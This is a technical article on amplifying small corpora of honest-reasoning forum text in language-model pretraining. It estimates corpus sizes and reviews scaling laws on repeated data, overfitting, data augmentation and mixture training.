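# Amplifying small corpora of honest reasoning by repetition and synthetic rephrasing

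## How much honest-reasoning text there is, and how much a training run needs

Very little of the text used to train language models comes from online communities whose members expect one another to say how sure they are, give evidence, treat opposing views fairly and admit error. Models may learn honest reasoning habits from this text. Amplifying it means giving it more weight in training than its size would otherwise give it, either by showing the model the same text many times or by having another language model write new versions of it.

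An honest-reasoning corpus is a body of text from communities whose norms include those four things. The text qualifies even if members fall short of the norms, for example by being poorly calibrated, so that the things they call 70% likely happen much more or less than 70% of the time.

### Pretraining in brief

In pretraining, a model reads text and predicts, at each point, what comes next. It reads in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. The loss measures how badly the predictions went. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually followed, that token adds −log p to the total, and the loss is the average over all tokens:

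loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Training nudges the model's internal weights, over and over, in whatever direction lowers this number.

The text comes from a training mixture of web pages, code, books and scientific papers, in proportions the developers choose. Most of it is generic text, the abundant web material that the model trains on once. Towards the end of this training, many developers switch to a smaller, more carefully selected mixture, a stage called midtraining. Post-training then uses example conversations and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

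Since the loss is an average over tokens, a source that supplies one token in a thousand has roughly a thousandth of the influence on the weights. The proportion is inexact because tokens the model already predicts well have less influence. This is why the size of a corpus matters, however good the writing in it.

### What makes a community's text a candidate

LessWrong is the usual first example of honest-reasoning text. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 as a community blog on human rationality, according to the EA Forum's history of the site. Authors there often open a post with an "epistemic status", a line or two on how confident they are and why, and many give percentage confidences for particular claims. Commenters can retract a comment, which marks it as retracted but leaves it in place.

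The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, runs on the same software and has similar habits. One post in *eaforum 260506*, a crawl of the forum from May 2026, tests a forecasting bot that its makers had advertised as superhuman. The author begins by warning that the work lies outside their own field, computational physics, and that readers should be sceptical. A corpus builder hopes to find notes like this, which give readers a reason to discount the argument before they read it.

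Forecasting sites go further, because forecasters state their confidence as a number that can later be checked against what happened. Metaculus asks a community of forecasters about future events and scores their forecasts, as its *FAQ* explains. Forecasters can attach written rationales, which *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) used to identify themes in their thinking about that epidemic. A builder with such text could, in principle, look up how each question turned out and keep only the writers whose confidence proved justified, which isn't possible with ordinary essays.

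On Reddit's ChangeMyView, members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Tan and colleagues' *Winning Arguments* (2016), which introduced the standard dataset from the forum, reports that moderators require posters to explain their view in at least 500 characters and reply to challengers promptly. Posters award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. *MoMoE* (2025), a study of automated moderation, lists forum rules that ban accusing others of bad faith and require top-level replies to challenge the poster.

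The same study lists the rules of AskHistorians, also on Reddit, which require commenters to know their topic, cite every quotation, and avoid speculation, anecdote and moralising. Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about whether well-known claims are true, is even stricter. Its guide for newcomers, *I am a new user here on Skeptics.SE*, requires references in every answer, bars personal stories and most original research, and warns that other users will check whether a reference supports the claim. Even sound theory is not enough on the site. For example, on the question of whether people get wetter running or walking in the rain, a moderator reports that the leading answer, which cites an experiment with real runners, had twelve times the votes of one that cites a geometrical argument.

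These communities encourage different virtues. Skeptics contributors rarely have reason to write "I'd say 60%", because the site rejects the kind of claim that would need such an estimate, while LessWrong authors speculate at length and give their probabilities. ChangeMyView rewards arguments that persuade, and people are sometimes persuaded of false things. A corpus from any one of these sites would cover part of the definition well and the rest thinly.

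Admitted error is the scarcest kind of honest reasoning. About one comment in ninety is labelled as changing someone's mind on ChangeMyView or as retracted on LessWrong. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in persuasion, counts 11,643 deltas, the marks users give to comments that changed their view, among 1,017,724 ChangeMyView comments, or about one for every 87. A crawl of LessWrong from May 2026 contains 10,239 retracted comments out of 906,338, or 1.1%. Both labels are imperfect, since people retract comments for reasons other than being wrong, and many more concede a point in plain words without using either label.

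### Counting the text

The LessWrong crawl allows a full count. It covers public posts up to 6 May 2026 and comments up to 9 May, with average lengths for both:

- 45,933 posts × 1,324 words ≈ 60.8 million words
- 906,338 comments × 106 words ≈ 96.1 million words
- total ≈ 157 million words, or about 204 million tokens at 1.3 tokens a word

All the text on the best-known forum of this kind comes to roughly 0.2 billion unique tokens, meaning the size of the corpus before any repetition.

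The least certain number here is the 1.3 tokens per word, a rule of thumb for ordinary English. Harley-ml counted 54.0 million words and 96.4 million tokens in *lesswrong*, a dataset of 26,517 LessWrong posts, or 1.79 tokens per word. That count used the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and older tokenizers tend to split text into more tokens. Links, formulas and leftover formatting, which can be extensive, probably raise the figure too. In the crawl's records, the average post takes up 19,154 characters of web code for 1,324 words, or over fourteen characters per word, compared with about six for plain English. At 1.79 tokens per word, the LessWrong total would rise to 280 million tokens, a real difference but still the same order of magnitude.

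More than three fifths of the words are in comments, and half the comments are 60 words or fewer. Much of the corpus therefore consists of short replies that make little sense without the post above them, so a training set has to keep the two together. Not all of the text is reasoning, since the posts include 2,095 event announcements and 5,516 links to material elsewhere. The site's staff marked only 738 posts (1.6%) as "curated", their label for the best work. Those posts would total about 1.3 million tokens at average length, and under 4 million at three times that length.

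Waiting for more text would not help much. The total has grown by an average of about 9 million words a year in the seventeen years since the site's founding, and at that pace it would double around 2043.

Data on the other communities is less complete. *eaforum 260506* contains 8,913 posts averaging 1,557 words, or 13.9 million words in total. It also contains 49,744 comments, but their average length isn't listed on its card. If they are as long as LessWrong's, the posts and comments together come to about 25 million tokens. The whole forum has more text than this, because the crawl is only a subset of the forum's history, according to the card. Some of the comments are "Executive summary" posts that a bot left under other people's writing. Matt Brooks scraped all of the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 to try automatically grading their reasoning, and has offered to share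 the data.

*I understand your perspective* (2026) gives the size of Tan and colleagues' ChangeMyView collection as 20,626 posts and 1,260,266 comments. If the comments are as long on average as LessWrong's, which is a guess, they would make about 170 million tokens. All of the collection dates from before 2016, so no language model wrote any of it, an advantage no new crawl can match. A later collection, which *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) uses to study persuasion, runs to September 2017 and has 65,169 opening posts, about three times as many.

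Forecasting rationales come in smaller amounts. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) uses 96,664 forecasts with justifications, covering 441 questions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) analyses 55,463 rationales from forecasting tournaments and finds most of them concise. Even at 106 words apiece, the larger of these sets would hold only 13 million tokens. Stack Exchange's site directory listed about 10,000 questions and 13,000 answers for Skeptics in October 2021. At 500 words each, the answers would total 8 or 9 million tokens.

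LessWrong, the partial EA Forum crawl and the early ChangeMyView comments add up to about 0.4 billion tokens. That count leaves out a lot, including a decade of later ChangeMyView threads, all of AskHistorians, Metaculus comments, and blogs and smaller forums with similar norms. Nobody has measured how much text of this kind exists in English, but suppose a generous ceiling of 5 billion tokens, more than twelve times the counted amount.

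### Against the budget of a training run

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish how much text they trained on. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In 2025, Moonshot AI reported 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Fifteen trillion tokens is therefore a reasonable round figure for a large run and isn't unusually high.

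In a run of that size, one reading of all of LessWrong would supply about one token in 74,000. Generic web text probably contains many of the forum's public pages already, so the usual starting point is something like this share and not zero. To raise it, a developer has to decide what fraction of all training tokens should come from the small corpus, repeats included. That fraction is the target share. The number of times the model sees each token of the corpus, the first time included, is the number of passes (many papers say "epochs"). One identity ties them together:

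passes = target share × total training tokens / unique tokens

The number of passes needed over the corpus is the target share times the total training tokens, divided by the size of the corpus. A 1% share of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion tokens, so a corpus of 204 million tokens would need about 735 passes. With the finer token count from Harley-ml's data, it would need about 535, which is not much better.

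| Share and stage | Slots to fill | Passes over LessWrong (0.204 billion tokens) | Passes over the generous total (5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of 15 trillion | 15 billion | 74 | 3 |
| 1% of 15 trillion | 150 billion | 735 | 30 |
| 1% of 36 trillion | 360 billion | 1,765 | 72 |
| 1% of a 100-billion-token midtraining stage | 1 billion | 5 | less than one |

The 1% is only a round number, since the share that would change a model's habits is unknown. For any chosen share, the identity gives the number of passes needed, which depends heavily on the training stage. A corpus that would have to be repeated hundreds of times in the main run needs only a handful of passes to reach the same share of a short midtraining stage, because the total in the numerator is 150 times smaller. But 1% of the short stage is also far less training in absolute terms, at a billion tokens instead of 150 billion.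 Whether late exposure makes up for the smaller amount has to be tested by experiment.

The identity also doesn't limit the number of passes, which could be 735 or 7,000. But a model learns less from each additional pass over the same text, and at some point begins to memorise it.

### Three ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to train on the corpus many times, perhaps repeating only selected parts. Repetition requires no preparation and keeps every sentence as its author wrote it, including the level of confidence the author intended, but it adds no new text.

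The other two increase the denominator. In rephrasing, a language model (the generator, not the model being trained) restates each document in other words or another format while keeping its content. If the generator makes ten restatements of every LessWrong document, each as long as the original, the corpus grows elevenfold and the 735 passes fall to about 67. Getting down to ten passes would take more than seventy restatements of every document. The real gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because another paraphrase of an argument is worth less than a new argument. A risk specific to this kind of text is that the generator may remove the honest statements of uncertainty that the corpus was meant to provide. For example, it might turn "I think this is probably right, though I haven't checked" into "this is right".

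Imitation is the most open-ended of the three. The generator writes new documents in the style of the corpus, on subjects the corpus doesn't cover, so the supply of unique tokens has no fixed limit. But the new text doesn't record any person's reasoning. A LessWrong author who writes "80%" has at least some reason for not writing 60%, whereas a generator may write it because a number usually appears there.

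All three remedies assume that a model trained on such text picks up the habits of the people who wrote it. There is a reasonable argument for this. If writers in these communities do hedge weakly supported claims (with "may" or "suggests") and state well-supported ones flatly, a model that can tell weak support from strong will predict their hedges better than one that can't, so minimizing the loss will push the model towards learning the difference.

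A model can lower its loss on honest-reasoning text in easier ways than learning to reason honestly. It can learn that "speculative" often follows "epistemic status" without learning when speculation is appropriate. When an author writes "I'd put this at 70%", predicting "70" lowers the loss just as much whether the estimate was good or absurd, and the text seldom records the outcome. The model may also associate this way of writing with the forum it came from and not use it when a user asks about a tax form or a recipe. Post-training then changes the model's behaviour again, with examples that may come from people who follow none of these norms.

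## What a repeated token is worth

Reaching a 1% share of a large training run would take hundreds of passes over LessWrong, and a model learns less from each pass than from the one before. Researchers have measured this decline, mostly in experiments that repeat the model's whole training set. These experiments are the simplest, and they give the basic laws, but the numbers change when the repeated text is mixed with generic text, as any developer of a general-purpose model would do with forum posts.

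### Repeats as discounted data

Most later work builds on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023). They trained more than 400 models on web text, for between one and 1,500 passes. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They measured loss on text held out of training, because loss on the training text keeps falling as a model memorises it.

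They began with the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to models that saw every token once:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with D′, the effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much. (They discounted surplus parameters in a similar way.) They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the repeat before it. U unique tokens are then worth U on the first pass, (1 − δ)U on the next, (1 − δ)²U on the one after, and so on. A smooth approximation to the sum is

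D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/k))

The constant k sets how slowly the value decays. The best fit was 15.4, which makes each repeat worth about 6% less than the last. The formula counts repeats and leaves out the first pass, so the paper's "15 repetitions" are 16 passes. Putting numbers into it gives:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique tokens | Value of the latest pass (fresh text = 1) |
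|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| 735 | 16.4 | 0 |

The effective data never exceeds 16.4 times the corpus, however many passes the model makes. By this formula, 735 passes over LessWrong's 204 million tokens would take 150 billion tokens of training and teach the model as much as 3.3 billion fresh tokens would.

There is good experimental evidence that the first four passes over a text are worth nearly as much as fresh text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, given the same total amount of training, averaged 20.9 on 19 language tasks after one pass, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after forty-four. In the journal version of the paper, Muennighoff,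 Rush and colleagues (2025) label their chart "At 40 epochs, repeating is worthless". This is slightly stronger than their formula implies, since it still gives the fortieth pass 8% of the value of fresh text.

### Two baselines

The value of a repeated token depends on what it is compared with. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared every repeated run with two single-pass runs of a model of the same size. The same-data baseline reads the same unique tokens once, and comparing against it shows whether a developer with no more text should keep training. The fresh-data baseline reads as many tokens as the repeated run, all of them new, so it uses the same amount of compute. The gap between the fresh-data baseline and the repeated run shows how much performance is lost by repeating text instead of training on new text.

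They define the value of a repeated token as

value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would bring the model to the same loss in one pass. A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as new text, 0 means that they added nothing, and a negative value means that they did harm.

In one experiment, a model with 59 million parameters was trained on two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss it would have reached on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore equivalent to 21.2 billion fresh tokens, so each repeated token was worth 0.85 of a fresh one on average. Chai and Xiong measure loss in bits per byte, the total of −log₂ p over a text divided by the text's length in bytes. With this much data, the loss hardly changes as the data grows, which makes the estimate imprecise.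 An error of 0.002 bits per byte would put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

The main evidence is a grid of 175 runs covering five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and up to 16 passes. With two passes, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens across the grid. With more passes, its value depended heavily on the number of training tokens per parameter. Between two passes and eight, the average value of a repeated token fell from about 0.9 to 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, and to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter.

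### The cost of repetition

Chai and Xiong found that a single quantity, z, predicts how much worse a repeated run does than its fresh-data baseline:

z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

The exponent is close to 1, so doubling z roughly doubles the penalty. The parameter count includes the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Embeddings can make up half of a very small model. One interpretation of the ratio is that a model with many parameters and little text has spare capacity to memorise that text.

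For a model with 200 million parameters, the formula gives:

| Unique tokens | Passes | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 3 × 200/1,000 = 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 204 million (LessWrong) | 4 | 3 × 200/204 = 2.9 | 0.064 |
| 204 million (LessWrong) | 16 | 15 × 200/204 = 14.7 | 0.36 |

When Chai and Xiong trained models for one pass over the same billion tokens, going from 14 million parameters to 2 billion lowered the loss by 0.15. Sixteen passes over LessWrong would raise this model's loss by more than twice that.

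The top row has 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio the Chinchilla work recommends, and its penalty of about 0.01 is small enough to overlook. This explains why Muennighoff and colleagues found almost no harm from four passes. The penalty for the same four passes is over five times as large on a corpus the size of LessWrong, because the model has only one unique token per parameter. "Four passes are safe" is therefore a poor rule for small corpora.

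### When another pass makes the model worse

The effective-data formula can't describe a run in which repetition leaves the model worse than a single pass would. Effective data always lies between U, if repeats are worthless, and D, if they are as good as new tokens. Since predicted loss falls as effective data rises, the highest loss the formula can predict is the loss after one pass over the unique tokens.

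Some repeats are harmful. Chai and Xiong had a matching single-pass run for 80 of their repeated runs, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss than the single pass, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte. The 21 included all fifteen runs with z above 11.3. The sixteen-pass example in the table, with z at 14.7, is in this range. This is overfitting, in which the model keeps improving on its training text by learning details that don't carry over to other text, and its predictions elsewhere get worse.

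Fitting the formula to such runs also worsens its predictions for ordinary ones. When Chai and Xiong fitted an effective-data law to the whole grid, its typical error was 13%, and it predicted a loss of 1.79 for a single-pass run that reached 1.28. They reduced the error to 3% by treating repeated tokens as fresh data and adding a separate penalty that grows with z.

They took the penalty from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). In that paper, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to single-pass runs, used it to predict repeated runs as if every token were new, and plotted the errors against the number of repeats. The errors grew faster than the number of repeats, so each extra pass did more damage than the last. In the resulting law, the model learns something from each repeat but also overfits more. The two effects roughly cancel at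 some number of passes, and beyond it the harm from overfitting is larger.

Muennighoff and colleagues had seen models get worse too. They left most of those runs out of their 182-run fit, arguing that a formula needn't cover them because a developer can stop training. That argument is fair when the aim is the lowest loss, but weaker for someone amplifying a small corpus, who may choose the number of passes to reach a target share and needs to know how much worse the model gets with too many passes.

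### How many passes are useful

Chai and Xiong define a critical pass count, at which repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones:

critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

The measured values were 4 to 5 passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10 to 12 passes at 300. Model size made almost no difference when tokens per parameter were equal.

Passing the critical count doesn't mean that the loss has started to rise. For that, Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens and looked for the number of passes with the lowest loss:

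| Parameters | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

The three smallest models, with 59 million parameters or fewer, showed no clear upturn even after 64 passes. Size matters here because all the models trained on the same corpus, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

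An honest-reasoning corpus is of the fixed kind, since a source such as LessWrong can't be enlarged to suit a bigger model. On its own, it would support only a very small model. For a fixed 0.5 billion tokens, slightly more than the three corpora counted earlier, the fitted law predicts the lowest loss from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes. Within the range Chai and Xiong tested, using more computing power than that, on either a larger model or more passes, raises the loss.

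The best number of passes also depends heavily on how the developer trains. Three experiments came close to the situation of a small model trained on LessWrong alone:

- Muennighoff and colleagues trained 146-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens and found 59 passes best.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens and found 16 best.
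- Chai and Xiong trained a 185-million-parameter model on 206 million tokens, almost exactly the estimated size of LessWrong, and found 4 best. Twelve passes were worse than one.

The teams used different text, training schedules and settings, so no single cause accounts for the spread from 4 to 59. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero and so discourages memorising, probably contributes. Chai and Xiong used none and warn that their constants may shift with it. The forms of their laws are probably more reliable than the numbers, and a developer would need to find the best pass count again for each training recipe.

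### The order and concentration of repeats

The order in which text is repeated can change a model's final loss, even when the number of repeats is the same. Chai and Xiong cut a billion tokens into blocks and trained models on them in different orders. Making repeated passes through the whole set worked well, and shuffling the blocks between passes changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Repeating each block several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46. A developer would make this mistake by training on the forum one year at a time, with several passes over each year.

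The usual check for overfitting, which looks for a wide gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on training text, wouldn't catch it. In a 511-million-parameter model with eight passes, repeating the blocks in a row shrank that gap from 0.10 to 0.005 but raised the loss on unseen text. The model had presumably forgotten the earlier blocks by the end, so its loss on them was close to its loss on new text.

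Spreading repeats over more text also helps a little. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same total training, the same amount of unique text and the same number of extra exposures. One showed a large subset twice, and the other showed a subset a third of that size four times. The loss was 0.004 higher for the smaller subset, a tiny difference, but it appeared in all 18 paired comparisons. Giving extra passes only to LessWrong's curated posts would similarly raise the loss, and their better writing would have to make up for that.

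The kind of text matters more. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 0.2 billion unique tokens of each. Loss fell on every source through four or eight passes. By sixteen passes, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Loss rose most on predictable text, in which a few tokens account for much of the total. Forum prose should behave more like books than code, provided the corpus builder first removes the web formatting that fills much of the LessWrong crawl.

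### Delaying overfitting

Overfitting starts later if the text looks different on each pass. Chen and colleagues tested ways of altering the text during training on the 150-million-parameter model mentioned above. They used ordinary next-token prediction for all their evaluations.

Some of the alterations damage the input. Masking replaces a fraction of the tokens with blanks, and random replacement swaps them for arbitrary ones, but the model still has to predict the original text. Others change the order, by reversing a passage so the model reads it right to left or by moving a middle section to the end for the model to fill in. In offset prediction, the model sometimes has to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one.

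| Alteration | Lowest loss (per token) | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Masking 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Randomly replacing 15% of tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reversing half the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Offset prediction, mostly of the next token | 3.870 | 60 |
| Filling in the middle, in half the passages | 3.947 | 16 |
| 5% replacement, reversal and offset prediction together | 3.805 | 68 |

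Combining the methods needs care, because delaying overfitting is useful only if the model is still learning in the meantime. Replacing 15% of the tokens instead of 5% in the last row's mixture delayed the lowest loss to pass 292, but that loss was 3.879, worse than with random replacement alone. Offset prediction failed entirely when all five distances were equally likely.

Chai and Xiong tried a gentler alteration that leaves the words intact. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, but they varied the split at random. In a 45-million-parameter model, this raised the loss slightly at four passes or fewer but lowered it by 0.022 bits per byte at eight and 0.154 at sixteen, so it is worth using only when the repetition is already heavy.

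These experiments used general web text, and honest-reasoning text might respond differently. Random replacement could weaken the link between evidence and confidence that the corpus is supposed to teach, because the model would have to predict "probably" from an argument in which one word in seven is nonsense. Varying the token splits avoids this problem because it keeps every word. Reversal also keeps every word, and it might help by letting the model see a LessWrong author's argument before predicting the "epistemic status" that normally comes first. It is an open question whether anything learned that way would carry over to a model that writes forwards.

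### Loss and reasoning habits

All these pass counts come from the average loss, and statements of confidence are a small part of any text. Suppose that one token in a hundred expresses how sure the writer is, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls by 10%. If those tokens are about as hard to predict as the rest, the overall loss falls by 0.1%, or roughly 0.001 bits per byte. Chai and Xiong treat differences below 0.002 as noise. A model could therefore learn or forget a good deal about when people hedge without any visible change in the loss curves. A developer could look for the change by measuring held-out loss on the confidence words alone.

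Overfitting may also do more harm to the teaching of calibration than the average suggests. Confident wrong predictions add the most to the loss, and a model that has memorised its training text tends to make them on new text. Overconfidence in predicting the next token doesn't necessarily lead to overconfidence stated in words, but it would be rash to assume that a corpus meant to teach calibration keeps doing so once held-out loss starts to rise.

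Benchmarks don't settle the matter either. Muennighoff and colleagues used tasks that cover skills such as common sense, reading and summarising, but none that measures whether a model's stated confidence is justified. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model with the lowest loss averaged 42.9% on five tests, while a model with a higher loss averaged 43.3% and plain training averaged 41.0%. Most of the higher-loss model's gain over plain training came from ten extra correct answers on COPA, a test with about a hundred questions. Chen and colleagues call the scores noisy at this scale.

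Some evidence suggests that reasoning can benefit from far more repetition than is useful for lowering pretraining loss. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on chosen examples, in this case long written-out chains of reasoning. For the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples could beat a single pass over a much larger set. The repeated examples also did less damage to the model's general knowledge, as measured by a multiple-choice exam. But a pretrained model can already write and reason to some degree, and may need only a few examples, often repeated, to settle into one way of doing it. A model that sees forum posts during pretraining has to learn the habit from a much earlier stage, and the posts don't come with checked answers.

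## Setting the number of passes for a small corpus in a large mixture

When a developer repeats forum posts in a general-purpose model's training data but keeps the surrounding web text fresh, the model can benefit from many more passes over the posts than the four or so that suit a training set repeated as a whole. In experiments with small models, the best number of passes ranged from about 5 to more than 30, depending on the model, the size of the corpus and the length of the training run.

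### The best number of passes

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, report more than 2,000 training runs at Apple, most of them mixing one scarce source with one abundant source. Their models had 101 million to 805 million parameters, excluding embeddings. In the main experiment, the abundant source was English web text and the scarce source was German web text, cut to 50 million, 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion tokens. They ran the same test with French, with Swahili, and with mathematical web pages cut to as few as 10 million tokens. For each scarce corpus, they tried many shares of the training mixture and measured the loss on held-out text of the same kind.

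When the share was high and the corpus small, the loss on German fell, levelled off and then rose as the model overfitted. The turning point depended on the number of passes, not the share. In a run of 10 billion tokens, a 20% share means two passes over a German corpus of 1 billion tokens but 40 passes over one of 50 million, so the same share can be safe for one corpus and harmful for another.

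The best number of passes grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. At the same length, larger models did best with fewer passes, since they memorise text more easily. They still reached a lower German loss than smaller models when the German share of the mixture was right. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. If those shares apply to the full runs, of about 10 billion and 54 billion tokens, each model made about 20 passes. The larger model's longer training seems to have made up for its lower tolerance of repetition.

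A rough estimate of the best number of passes is good enough. In a further experiment with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, using any pass count within a wide range was no worse than using the best count and training 10% less. The exact numbers may also depend on the training recipe. Sedova and colleagues kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant after a short warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of a run.

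The same experiment suggests setting the number of passes separately for each community. Using 35 passes for Wikipedia and 17 for the larger set of papers gave a lower average loss than the best shared number. By that logic, the EA Forum's 25 million tokens should get more passes than ChangeMyView's 170 million. The case for separate numbers is weaker for the EA Forum and LessWrong, because their posts are so similar that a pass over one probably counts partly as a pass over the other.

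### A scaling law for mixtures

To predict the best share, Sedova and colleagues adapted the effective-data formula from single-source training. Their law has three steps:

D_T = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(passes − 1)/k)))

D_eff = (1 − share) × D + τ × D_T

loss on the scarce text = E + A/D_eff^α + γ × share

Here U counts only the scarce corpus, while D covers the whole run. The first line applies the single-source formula to the scarce corpus alone.

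The second line adds the generic text, (1 − share) × D, without a discount because none of it repeats. The constant τ is the value of a fresh scarce token, measured in generic tokens. If τ is 3, one new German token lowers the loss on German as much as three English tokens do.

The third line keeps two parts of the Chinchilla formula, the constant E and a term that shrinks as data grows. It adds γ × share, a penalty for giving the scarce source a large part of the mixture.

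A second version covers models with different numbers of parameters, N:

loss on the scarce text = E + C/N^β + B × N^δ/D_eff^α + γ × share

The term C/N^β, also from the Chinchilla formula, shrinks as model size grows, which lowers the predicted loss. The factor N^δ represents the faster overfitting of large models by making a shortage of effective data raise the predicted loss more in a larger model.

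The second line of the law also shows when to stop repeating. Raising the share swaps generic tokens for repeated ones. In the latest pass, a repeated token is worth τ × e^(−(passes − 1)/k) generic tokens, so effective data peaks when that value has fallen to 1, which happens at

passes = 1 + k × ln τ

With k at 15, this gives about 17 passes if τ is 3, about 7 if τ is 1.5, and one if τ is 1. The penalty term lowers all of these. Nobody has measured τ for honest-reasoning text. It may well be lower than for German, because training on generic English already gives a model most of what it needs to predict a forum post. A lower τ means fewer useful passes.

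Sedova and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first half of each run and predicting the second. Following its recommended share would have wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with using the best share throughout. Following a law that treats repeated tokens as new would have wasted 88%. The fitted law's predictions were less reliable for a model larger than any in the fit. The waste was 24% for mathematics and 58% for German, and for French and Swahili it was at least 94%, partly because the experiments covered a narrower range of shares.

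A developer can use the law to choose a share for a run of known length. But like the single-source formula, it can't predict when a run at that share will start to get worse, as some of the German runs did.

### Why generic text delays overfitting

In the formula, generic text helps because its contribution never levels off. The underlying reason is probably how training changes the weights. When a model trains on one small corpus, every pass reinforces the changes that help it recall each passage. In a mixture, most updates come from text for which recalling that passage is useless. These updates tend to wear away changes that help with only one passage and preserve changes that help with text in general. If a model made 20 evenly spaced passes over LessWrong in a run of 15 trillion tokens, it would train on about 750 billion other tokens between repetitions of a post.

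An experiment at the training-data company DatologyAI supports this explanation. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. Up to 5% of the tokens came from a specialised set of about 300 million tokens, containing either music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5%, the model made 33 passes over the set, spread across the whole run. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the same set alone until the loss on held-out text from the set began to rise.

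During fine-tuning, which used no general text, overfitting began after about five passes. The model that had already been trained for 33 passes on the music mixed with general text overfitted less than a model that had not been trained on the music before.

Early exposure also lowered the final loss compared with fine-tuning alone, by 2.0% on music, 1.5% on proofs and 0.8% on chemistry. On music, the model matched the ordinary method's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen the proofs until fine-tuning.

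An honest-reasoning corpus would probably gain less than musical notation, because forum posts are much closer to ordinary web text. Baek and colleagues attribute the small gain on chemistry to its similarity to the general text, and they tested this idea on a model that learned to translate English into Japanese. When they raised the amount of ordinary Japanese in pretraining from 0.1% to 10%, the benefit of including translations early fell from about 5% to 2%.

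The best share in these experiments fell as the run got longer, because a fixed share gives more passes in a longer run. For the music set, converting the shares into passes gives:

- In runs shorter than 30 billion tokens, a 10% share was best, which is at most 10 passes.
- The 10% run started to get worse between 50 billion and 70 billion tokens, after about 17 to 23 passes.
- At 200 billion tokens, shares of 2% to 5% were best, or 13 to 33 passes.
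- At about 280 billion tokens, a 2% share (19 passes) overtook a 5% share (47 passes).

These numbers agree fairly well with Apple's, even though the text, models and training recipes all differed. Baek and colleagues also found a formula that can describe the upturn. They write the loss on unseen text as the sum of the loss on the training text, which falls throughout, and the gap between the two losses, which rises:

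loss on unseen text = (A × T^−a + C) + G × T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens so far, and the other quantities are constants for a given share. The exponent g was positive but below 1, so the gap grew more and more slowly. The formula, fitted to runs with shares up to 5%, correctly predicted that a 10% run would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens.

### When to add a very small corpus

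Spreading a corpus over the whole run works less well when the corpus is tiny. Baek and colleagues cut the music set to 30 million and 3 million tokens and tried shares from 0.1% to 5%. In runs of 40 billion tokens, early exposure helped for every set size. By 120 billion tokens, the benefit was shrinking for the two smaller sets, and early exposure sometimes did harm.

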